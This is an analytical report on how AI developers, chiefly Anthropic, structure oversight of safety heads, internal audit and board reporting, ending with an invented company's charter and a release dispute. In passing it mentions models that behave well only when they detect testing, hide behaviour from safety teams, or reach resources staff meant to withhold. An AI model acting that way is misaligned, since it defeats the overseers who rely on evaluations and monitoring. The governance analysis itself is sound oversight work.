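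Giving the post to someone like Kaplan has advantages. He can judge a technical risk assessment himself, and a chief executive would find a co-founder harder to ignore than a hired manager. But if he thinks a model is too dangerous to release, he is objecting to the product of research he helps lead. As a co-founder, he also presumably owns a valuable stake in the company.

### Reporting lines in the policy

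The policy doesn't specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them or whom they work for. Anthropic may have settled these matters in other documents, but they are the first things an internal audit charter would cover.

| Matter | Chief audit executive, under the IIA's Standards | Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment and removal | Board authorises | Not specified |
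| Boss | Board for substance, an executive for administration | Not specified |
| Operating decisions | Makes none | Approves model development and deployment |
| Main report | Goes to the board from the auditor | Chief executive and officer approve it, then share it with the board |
| Disagreement with the chief executive | Auditor must give the board the facts | No rule |
| Private session with directors | Asked of the board | No rule |

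Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and on the development or release that follows from it. If both must agree, the officer can block a release, whereas an auditor can only tell the board about a problem.

However, the officer would lose that power if dismissed. Twitter's chief executive dismissed his head of security during a dispute over what the board had been told, and nothing in Anthropic's policy would prevent a similar dismissal. Kaplan's standing as a co-founder probably protects him, but a successor hired from outside wouldn't have that protection.

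According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley will then apply to it, and so will the NYSE's rule on internal auditors if Anthropic lists there. Neither entitles the Responsible Scaling Officer to meet privately with anyone.

### What the board and the Trust receive

Anthropic has a second body that oversees management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who all served as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a group of experts with the power, over time, to elect a majority of the company's directors. Kingston notes in a forum comment that Trust-appointed directors became a majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, which Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026. The Trust also appoints its own members, and Anthropic has announced that the newest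 is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. So most directors don't owe their seats to the chief executive, although they still depend on executives for information.

Much of that information comes in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how its safeguards work, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff experts write a draft and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and promptly send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the internal criticism.

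Sending the criticism is a good idea because it shows the directors where the company's own staff thought the argument was weak. But the directors normally see it after the chief executive has approved the decision, so objecting means asking him to reverse it.

The policy makes an exception for marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what already exists. Anthropic might find that a new model could help someone make a weapon, but argue that a competitor's model already offers as much help. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring approval here is sensible because every developer can make the same argument about the others. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major part, and it may well be the two people who would otherwise make the final decision.

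The Trust's access improved in April 2026. According to Anthropic's version history, version 3.2 of the policy required regular briefings for the Trust and let it request a public or private outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The Trust can therefore have people outside Anthropic check the officer's work, which is closer to an auditor's functional reporting line than anything the policy gives the officer. But the policy doesn't specify who gives the briefings or require the trustees to meet anyone without the chief executive.

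### A harder question for directors

The questions directors need to ask also changed in 2026. Earlier versions of the policy tied capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate ones in place. Version 3.0, from February, dropped that promise in its general form. For future models, it mostly calls for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable, without listing the controls.

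Anthropic (2026) said the old thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either.

If the company's own scientists couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, directors couldn't have told either. But a part-time director can check fairly easily whether a listed safeguard is in place. Judging whether a long technical argument is sound is much harder, and a director will probably rely on the people who wrote it.

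An outside firm is supposed to review Anthropic's compliance about once a year, but the policy limits this review to procedure, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the Trust received a Risk Report on time without checking whether the report's conclusion was right. SVB had a consultant's study to support its new assumption about deposits, and a reviewer who checked only procedure might well have approved that assumption.

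Anthropic has at least published some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, which is more serious because such tests can make a model look safer than it is. The company concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk. That may be true, but an auditor's job is to judge the risk independently of the people responsible for the lapses.

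### Complaints from staff

Anthropic's employees can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can send the complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one person who can receive it must be a director. The company also promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting.

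The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, substantiated or not. If the updates left out unsubstantiated reports, an executive could keep a complaint from the directors by deciding that it had no merit. The company must promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The complaints procedure in Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't cover such a report.

The policy has no matching guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, who must approve the same decisions as the officer. A separate reporting policy that Anthropic published in March 2026 may address this. It expanded the reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help those with concerns but little evidence.

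Anthropic also shows the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it promised them to all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with a few redactions because the company wanted to restrict some very sensitive information as it grew. Two hundred readers are still a useful check, because if an executive left a failed test out of a report, any of them could notice the omission and complain.

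### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. The first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

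A second arrangement looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the research group that also examined the Hugging Face attack. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six team members have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

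Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though talks with Anthropic had since become easier.

METR will report to the public. CNA's article describes METR's right to publish but no reporting line to the board or the Trust. Directors can read a public report, and publication makes it hard for management to hide a finding. But a published assessment may arrive after a decision, and it will leave out whatever Anthropic has redacted. METR could tell the directors what was redacted in a private session, if its agreement with Anthropic allows that. It could also use the session to raise early suspicions that it isn't ready to publish.

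Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that bank examiners work for a government agency that can punish the bank, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Facebook's privacy assessor, whose private meetings with directors are required, is a better model for a reporting line.

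Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo evaluates models, so it has an interest in evaluators having influence, but the unresolved supervisory findings at Silicon Valley Bank support its point.

The policy's older rules require Anthropic to get outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. In November 2026 the company said it had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. If that part concerns the research threshold, Anthropic must now get outside review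 of a heavily redacted report.

External reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and then have 30 days to comment, so the directors may have finished discussing it before they hear an outside opinion. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier and may eventually make this a requirement.

### Other developers' frameworks

Few other developers describe a comparable officer in their frameworks. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. The paper gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

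| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Overall score, highest | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Overall score, median | 18% |
| Overall score, lowest | 8% (Cohere) |
| Governance, median | 20% |
| Governance, combining the best score on each criterion | 75% |
| Executive risk officer, median | 0% |
| Executive risk officer, Anthropic | 75% |
| Executive risk officer, Microsoft, G42 and Cohere | 25% each |
| Internal audit | 0% for seven of the twelve |

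Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. The study found nothing comparable in the other eight frameworks, which include those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The large gap between the median and the best combined score on governance suggests that a typical company could improve a lot by copying its competitors. Companies also don't have to wait for new science to improve governance, because banks and airlines have already worked out many of the roles.

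These scores measure published promises, not what companies do. A developer could have a strong safety head who meets the directors alone every month and still score zero because its framework doesn't mention the post, while a developer with a weak safety head could score high. Stelling and colleagues caution that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so Anthropic's 75 percent doesn't settle whether one person should both approve releases and receive complaints about them. Their benchmark also comes largely from earlier work by one of the study's researchers, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently.

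Anthropic's score is now out of date. The company rewrote its policy two months after the study and had revised it four more times by July 2026. The new versions give the Trust more information and more control over outside reviews, which would probably raise the governance score. But they no longer list required safeguards for future models, and the study favoured frameworks that specify safeguards in advance, so the overall score could have risen or fallen.

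## Proposals, pledges and rules for AI developers

Few AI developers have promised to set up internal audit for the safety of their models, despite much encouragement. Schuett made an academic case for it in 2023, the European Union included a version in a code of practice in 2025, and six technology companies signed a White House accord with similar elements in September 2026. All three mostly concern checking the safety head's work, and do much less to establish whom the safety head reports to or who can dismiss them.

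### Schuett's separate auditor

A 2023 expert survey on good practice at AI companies, which Schuett helped run, touched on internal audit. When he revised his own article in 2024, he knew of no other study that had considered internal audit for companies trying to build very general AI. His starting point is that a developer's tests of its own models can go wrong in ways the testers are unlikely to notice.

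The company may never test for a dangerous capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use, so auditors could predict later test results from early ones. If the predictions were poor, directors would know not to rely too heavily on the tests. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and Schuett suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could look for this deception themselves.

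The people who build a model often also test it during training, and they usually want to release it. Schuett suggests that auditors oversee discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations. But an auditor who helps decide what a result means can't independently check that conclusion later.

Auditors would also check whether the company follows its safety framework. At the time of Schuett's paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff had a strong reason to decide that the safeguards were good enough and to follow the framework only superficially. Auditors could check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents. Such an audit has probably become harder at Anthropic. Auditors need a fixed criterion to compare events with, and Anthropic's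 policy no longer lists required safeguards for future models.

Schuett divides reporting to the board between two people. A chief risk officer tells the directors how much risk the company is running, and a chief audit executive tells them how far to trust that report. At an AI developer, the safety head might report that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and the auditor would report whether the tests behind that claim were sound. Schuett therefore proposes a second person for the directors to hear from, not a new reporting line for the safety head. At Silicon Valley Bank, such a person could have told the directors that a measure was back within its limit only because of a new assumption.

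He also thinks internal audit could receive complaints from employees. Suppose an engineer is convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't work for the head of research. Because they work for the company, the engineer can show them confidential material without leaking it. They could take the case to the board and advise the engineer on protection against retaliation.

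Schuett admits that this isn't a typical job for internal auditors. WorldCom's accountants stayed silent, which indirectly supports him, but an independent auditor would have been less help to Boeing's employees, who feared their own managers.

### Friction, capture and skill

Schuett expects researchers and executives to find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and some to resist them for fear of what the auditors might find. Auditors could also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks that auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, and that the directors might then have had the company repeat the assessment, which could have taken weeks or months.

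He replies that such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company too. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that rushing can be expensive, but it's a weak argument for internal audit because Bard's mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous, and a team that audits risk management might not have caught them. A company that expects a competitor to release first may still decide that the delay would lose it more money than it saves.

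He also warns that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, as they did at Wells Fargo. He proposes adding outsiders, such as external auditors, ethics boards and independent red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. Outsiders help only if someone other than the executives chooses them and hears from them. WorldCom's external auditor, Arthur Andersen, apparently never told the audit committee that staff had denied Andersen access to the ledger.

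Auditors also need the ability and the will to find problems. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI, so Schuett would train auditors in AI, train AI governance specialists in auditing, and give both groups AI tools. Training would do more for ability than for will, which Wells Fargo's 1,100 auditors seem to have lacked more than skill. If the auditors use the developer's own models as tools, a model that hides its behaviour from the safety team might also hide it from them.

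Schuett concludes that these limits don't outweigh the benefits. He cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but as far as he could tell, no frontier developer had an internal audit team to study. He also doesn't think companies should be left to adopt the idea voluntarily, and he expects governments will eventually have to regulate them.

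### Design choices

Schuett left open how a developer would set up the team and what it would do each day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) address those questions in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They divide the possible work into three kinds of audit.

| Audit | A question it might answer | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Do the filters still block dangerous answers when a skilled user tries to get around them? | Findings date quickly, and the work needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
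| System | Would staff notice someone copying an unreleased model, and could they stop it? | Can't establish how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Can pass a company whose technical controls don't work |

Governance audits are the cheapest because auditors can do most of the work with interviews and documents, but the results can be misleading. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but its staff had not fixed known software flaws. Gomez and colleagues recommend auditing all three levels over time, so that the weaknesses of one kind of audit matter less.

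A system audit would have covered OpenAI's trouble before the Hugging Face attack. Auditors could have sampled earlier alerts, followed each one from the monitoring tool to the person on call, and checked who decided that the test could continue. That might have shown, before the alert of 27 June, that OpenAI had no rule on reporting such events upward.

The researchers then compare three ways to staff the team, including using employees and hiring an outside firm. Employees know the company, can follow a problem until someone fixes it, and already work inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about how the company works, and the company has to share more secrets with it. The firm may also hope to sell the company consulting services.

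Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive on the company's staff who brings in outside specialists, such as a biosecurity expert or a team of hackers, for jobs that need skills the company's auditors lack. The executive owns the audit plan, keeps the most sensitive material in-house and makes sure someone follows up the findings. This also suits a young company because it can change the balance of in-house and outside work later. The British bank Monzo started with outsourced auditors in 2018, moved to a shared arrangement, and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

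The researchers' ratings are judgements, since no developer had tried the options. They rate the mixture "high" for independence, above a purely in-house team, provided the company governs it properly. That rating seems fair if the board approves the audit budget and the chief audit executive chooses the specialists. But if the chief executive has to sign each contract, management can keep out an unwelcome specialist without changing the audit plan.

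Audits are harder to schedule at an AI company than at a bank. The IIA requires auditors to reassess a company's risks at least once a year, and companies usually audit their high-risk areas about that often. Major AI models appeared roughly every 110 days at the time of the paper, so an annual audit of model tests would miss two releases out of three. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, more frequent ones for fast-changing risks, and automated checks of records such as access logs. They also recommend short unscheduled reviews after an incident. Even these take six to eight weeks, about half the time between two releases, and every audit takes up the time of safety staff who must answer the auditors' questions.

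The IIA expects auditors to have unrestricted access. That is risky at an AI developer, where the most sensitive material includes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The researchers would match access to the task. Anyone auditing governance needs organisation charts, board minutes and interviews, but probably not the weights. Someone testing whether the weights are secure may need technical records, which they could read in a controlled room without taking copies.

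Outside evaluators have worked with partial access before. METR reviewed the method behind one set of OpenAI's tests from documents alone. OpenAI also gave Apollo Research limited, temporary access to two models' internal reasoning to look for signs of scheming. If auditors can't see enough to reach a firm conclusion, they should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, and why.

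WorldCom's executives kept auditors out of part of the accounting system. An AI executive with something to hide could do the same and give the risk of theft as a plausible excuse. As a safeguard, the directors could approve the access rules beforehand and have the auditor report every refusal to them.

### Commitment 8 of the European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As Gomez and colleagues summarise it, the company must define and document who assesses its handling of those risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body.

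The Code gives the example of a chief audit executive, supported by an internal audit team or equivalent, as someone who could do this. Monitoring the risks is a separate job, and the Code recommends giving it to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, a condition that would rule out many chief scientists.

The company still decides how to staff and organise the assurance work. It could apparently satisfy the commitment with an assurance head whom the chief executive hires, pays and can dismiss, and whom the directors never meet privately. The Code carries no penalties, but the European Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act, so a signatory has some reason to follow the Code.

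OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code doesn't seem to have led to many public promises about internal audit, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored five months later got zero for it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four layers. Each company will run internal controls on its models, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that any problems get fixed.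 An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will oversee all of this.

This resembles the Three Lines Model with an outside auditor added, except that "independent" describes only the outside auditor and the board committee in the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies promise only to "empower an internal team". A company could give that job to the safety head whose staff designed the controls, and the directors would then receive the safety head's review of their own staff's work. The signatories may have meant something stricter, since the clause on the committee refers to "internal and external auditors".

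That clause contains the most useful promise for safety heads, that the committee will "receive reports from the teams operating the controls". A safety head typically leads at least one of those teams. So six companies have publicly agreed that some of their directors will hear from the people who do the safety work, not just from the chief executive. However, the reports could still pass through the chief executive's office, and the chief executive could attend every meeting.

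| Matter | EU commitment 8 | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal check | Company assigns responsibility for it | Internal team |
| Who receives the results | Board or equivalent body | Independent board committee |
| Appointment, pay and removal of the head | No rule | No rule |
| Private sessions with directors | No rule | No rule |
| Enforcement | Indirect, through the EU's AI Act | None |

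Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* says it has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. It also doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

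The signatories met administration officials again on 3 December and accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

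The order of these dates is unfortunate because a company could keep to the timetable and still let its executives choose both the head of the internal team and the outside auditor before the committee had met. Sarbanes-Oxley took the choice of external auditor away from executives so that they could not pick who checked their work. Directors can still insist on making the appointments, and OpenAI's safety committee has existed for more than two years, but a new committee might spend its first meeting hearing from reviewers whom executives had already chosen.

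The White House's December statement also says the job of the team and the auditor is to "monitor model safety". This may only be shorthand, but taken literally, it is a different job from the one in the accord, because monitoring models is second-line work and someone else would have to check it.

### State laws

No federal law yet requires any of this. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, states have begun to require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. California has also created a process for validating AI auditors. These laws could produce better evidence about safety, but an audit helps directors only if they receive it and can question its author.

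One provision of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing is not shared with that person. The procedure is similar to the one for accounting complaints in Sarbanes-Oxley, and it covers complaints about a chief executive, for which Anthropic's scaling policy has no special rule. But it does not give directors a regular meeting with the safety head.

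Congress is considering a bill called the FRONTIER Act, which the law firm Crowell & Moring says includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. Whether the bill would help a safety head depends on details such as who can dismiss that person, and "strong corporate governance" is too vague to specify them.

### What a stock listing would add

An AI developer listed on the New York Stock Exchange would need internal auditors under rule 303A.07, but one listed on Nasdaq would not.

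On 26 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had filed to list on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT (Anthropic, 2026). IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* cited media reports that trading could start as early as the week before Thanksgiving. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also trade on Nasdaq. The choice of exchange would also matter for OpenAI if it sold shares.

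A company of Anthropic's size will almost certainly employ internal auditors, because the managers of a listed company have to assess its financial controls every year. The listing may matter more for who holds power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will still elect a majority of the directors. Because of the founders' votes, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", so Nasdaq requires it to have an independent audit committee but not a majority of independent directors.

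Jared Kaplan is one of the seven. If he is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, directors who met him alone would be hearing from one of the company's controlling owners, so he would be less useful as an independent source.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company and letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the directors it elects may be independent but still need expert help to judge a risk assessment.

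Founder control is common at such companies. The business reporter Cory Weinberg writes that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before its public offering in June, and that Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its shares. Directors are less free to protect a safety head from a founder who can replace them, regardless of whom the safety head reports to.

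Even a good internal audit team at a listed AI developer won't necessarily examine the company's models. The rules that give companies a reason to hire internal auditors mainly concern financial reporting, so a new team will probably be mostly accountants and spend its first years on the accounts. It might check who can approve a billion-dollar contract for computing power but never check who can copy the model weights. Boeing had internal auditors, but its directors still had no regular way to hear about aircraft safety.

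Anthropic's filing contains a good argument for broadening the audit plan to include model safety. Its risk section runs to about 94 pages and lists the risk that damage from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia, citing The Wall Street Journal. A chief audit executive who accepted that assessment could hardly leave model safety out, and an audit committee could require its inclusion without waiting for a new law.

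A listing would also make voluntary promises easier to enforce. If a listed company falsely tells investors that an independent committee reviews its safety controls, shareholders can sue.

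## A design for a safety head with two reporting lines

Calder is an AI developer invented for this illustration. It has 1,200 employees and seven directors. Three non-executive directors form a board safety committee that meets every 90 days and can halt a release. Unless the committee halts a release, the chief executive decides when a model is ready. The safety head works for the chief executive and leads 80 people, who test models for dangerous capabilities, write the safety framework and design most of the safeguards.

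The directors want to hear about safety problems from someone besides the chief executive. They could give the safety head two reporting lines. Or they could leave the safety head under the chief executive and give two lines to a new safety auditor, who would check the safety team's work but do none of it. A third option is to hire the auditor and also let the safety head reach the committee directly.

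### Who gets the line to the board

| Matter | Two lines for the safety head, no auditor | Two lines for an auditor only | Two lines for an auditor, access for the safety head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Committee approves | Committee approves the auditor's, chief executive the safety head's | Committee approves both |
| Work plan | Committee approves | Committee approves the auditor's, chief executive the safety head's | Committee approves the auditor's and comments on the safety head's |
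| Appointment | Committee must agree | Committee must agree on the auditor only | Committee must agree on both |
| Removal | Committee must agree | Committee must agree on the auditor only | Committee must agree on both |
| Pay | Committee approves | Committee approves the auditor's only | Committee approves both |
| Who can stop a release | Chief executive or committee; safety head can hold it until the committee decides | Chief executive or committee | Chief executive or committee; safety head can hold it until the committee decides |
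| Who checks the safety head | Nobody, unless the committee hires an outside firm | Auditor | Auditor |

The row on pay follows the IIA's *Model Internal Audit Activity Charter* (2017) rather than the looser current Standards, because a chief executive who controlled the safety head's bonus could tie it to launch dates.

Giving the safety head both reporting lines is the cheapest option, and it resembles the Federal Reserve's rule for bank risk officers. A developer with 50 employees might reasonably choose it. But it would give the directors no assurance. The IIA's *Governing the Internal Audit Function* calls internal audit's independent assurance role unique within an organisation, and a safety head doesn't acquire that role by reporting to the same directors. Under Standard 7.1, the committee would still need someone else to check the safeguards.

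If only the auditor has two reporting lines, as in Schuett's proposal, Calder avoids the self-review problem, but warnings reach the directors more slowly because the auditor normally arrives after the work is finished. The safety head may know about a bad test result the same day but has no protected way to tell the directors, and the chief executive can dismiss a safety head who objects too loudly.

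Calder therefore hires the auditor and gives the safety head access as well. This costs more, and the directors will sometimes hear two conflicting accounts, though they will at least know where to look when that happens. Facebook's privacy order similarly requires privacy officers whom executives can't dismiss and an outside assessor who meets the directors alone. The chief executive still approves the safety head's work plan, because directors who meet four times a year can't manage a team of 80.

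The auditor can't stop a release under any of these arrangements. Stopping one would be a management decision, which the auditor might later have to judge.

### Why quarterly sessions are too slow

If the committee meets every 90 days and a concern is equally likely to arise on any day, the safety head will wait an average of 45 days, and up to 90, to raise it at the next meeting.

A 45-day wait may be too long because threats can change quickly. Gomez and colleagues give an example from a single quarter. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A director who learned about the threat at one quarterly meeting could have been wrong about it by the next.

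A committee that meets every 90 days would have more trouble with releases. It would always meet at least once in the 110 days or so that Gomez and colleagues give as the gap between major releases, but many worrying results come in the last few weeks, when staff test the finished model. If final testing takes 21 days, a concern that arises at a random point in that time comes, on average, 10.5 days before the launch. The chance that a scheduled meeting falls in between is 10.5 divided by 90, or about 12 percent. In the other 88 percent of cases, the directors would first discuss the concern after the release.

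Incidents can leave just as little time. OpenAI had 14 days between its alert of 27 June 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face. A committee with a fixed quarterly schedule would have had a 16 percent chance of meeting in that time, and one with a monthly schedule would have had a 47 percent chance. To be certain of meeting, the directors would have needed a session every two weeks, and at most of those sessions they would have had nothing urgent to discuss.

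It makes more sense to let certain events trigger a session. Gomez and colleagues suggest extra audits after safety incidents, unexpected gains in capability, and test results that cross a threshold set in advance. They also suggest an unscheduled review if a company releases a model without the required safety approval. Calder uses the same events to trigger private sessions and adds two more: a model gets access to something that staff meant to keep from it, or a manager refuses to give records to either officer. The safety head must tell the committee's chair within a day, and the chair must hold a session within two days after that. This cuts the longest wait from 90 days to three, provided someone tells the safety head about the event.

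The triggers have to be fairly narrow, because directors would soon start skimming the notices if they arrived every week. The quarterly sessions are still useful for concerns that match no trigger, such as a research team that has become slower to share its results.

### The charter

Calder's directors write down what the two officers may do. The main terms are:

1. Either officer may read any record and question any employee alone if it bears on the officer's work. The officer reports every refusal to the committee.
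2. Each officer sends papers straight to the committee. The chief executive may attach comments but may not change the papers or hold them back.
3. At every scheduled meeting, the committee sees the safety head, the auditor and the chief executive separately, for 30 minutes each.
4. Either officer may call a private session between meetings without giving management a reason. The chair must hold it within two days.
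5. When either officer and the chief executive disagree about safety, each writes down their position, their evidence and what would change their mind. The committee receives both versions unedited and records its decision and reasons.
6. The safety head may hold a release until the committee decides. The committee must decide within seven days.
7. The auditor may not check anything that he or she designed, ran or approved in the previous 12 months.
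8. Before either officer leaves, the committee meets that person alone. A named deputy takes over the officer's access the same day.

The terms on access and on the auditor's past work follow the IIA's *Model Internal Audit Charter for the Public Sector* (2024). Under that template, the chief audit executive also tells the governing body when management accepts a risk that may be too high, and Calder's fifth term extends that duty to the safety head. Asking each side what would change their mind is an addition meant to help directors choose the next test.

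The first term has one exception. Because of the risk of theft, the committee approves separate rules for access to model weights.

Calder's rule on papers goes further than the IIA's model charter, which has the chief audit executive disclose any interference with how auditors communicate their results. Disclosure comes after the interference, by which time the directors may have acted on the altered version. At Wells Fargo, someone removed the share of dismissed staff from a presentation before the board's risk committee saw it. Letting the chief executive add comments is fair, since safety heads make mistakes too.

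The general version of the template, the IIA's *Internal Audit Charter*, sets no frequency for private meetings. Calder's charter includes a private meeting in every committee meeting so that no one has to ask for it.

The charter also has to define "the committee" as directors who hold no executive post, because a company's "governance board" may be made up of its own managers. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 half marks for reporting on risk to senior management and the board, based on a promise to share test results with two bodies at least every six months. These are an executive committee and G42's Frontier AI Governance Board, whose members are its chief responsible AI officer, two other heads of department and its general counsel. G42's directors may well hear about the results some other way, but the quoted promise doesn't require it.

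Finally, the chief executive signs the charter. The IIA's public-sector template makes that signature optional, but it's worth requiring at Calder, because a chief executive who agreed to the terms before a dispute will find it harder to call them disloyal during one.

### A release dispute, day by day

Calder plans to release a new model on day 12. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that breaks into a simulated company network in at least 20 percent of attempts. In the official test, the model succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts, or 12 percent.

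On day 1 a tester repeats the test but gives the model eight hours per attempt instead of two. The model succeeds in 13 of 50 attempts, or 26 percent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 16 and 40 percent, so the model may or may not be over the threshold. The tester tells the safety head that afternoon. The committee's next scheduled meeting is on day 53.

On day 2 the safety head reports the new result to the chief executive and the head of research, and recommends postponing the launch. The head of research objects that two hours is the official limit and that few attackers would pay for eight. Because the result crosses a threshold, the safety head has to notify the committee's chair, and sends the chief executive a copy of the notice.

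On day 3 the chief executive offers to monitor customers more closely but keeps the launch date, so the safety head puts a hold on the release. Each writes a page for the committee. They agree only that a larger test would settle whether the model is over the threshold when given eight hours per attempt.

The three directors meet by video on day 4. They see the safety head alone for 40 minutes, then the chief executive, then the head of research, and ask each of them where the two-hour limit came from. The head of research thinks it is in the safety framework, but the safety head says it comes from a testing manual. The directors ask for 200 more attempts at eight hours each, and have the auditor find out who is right.

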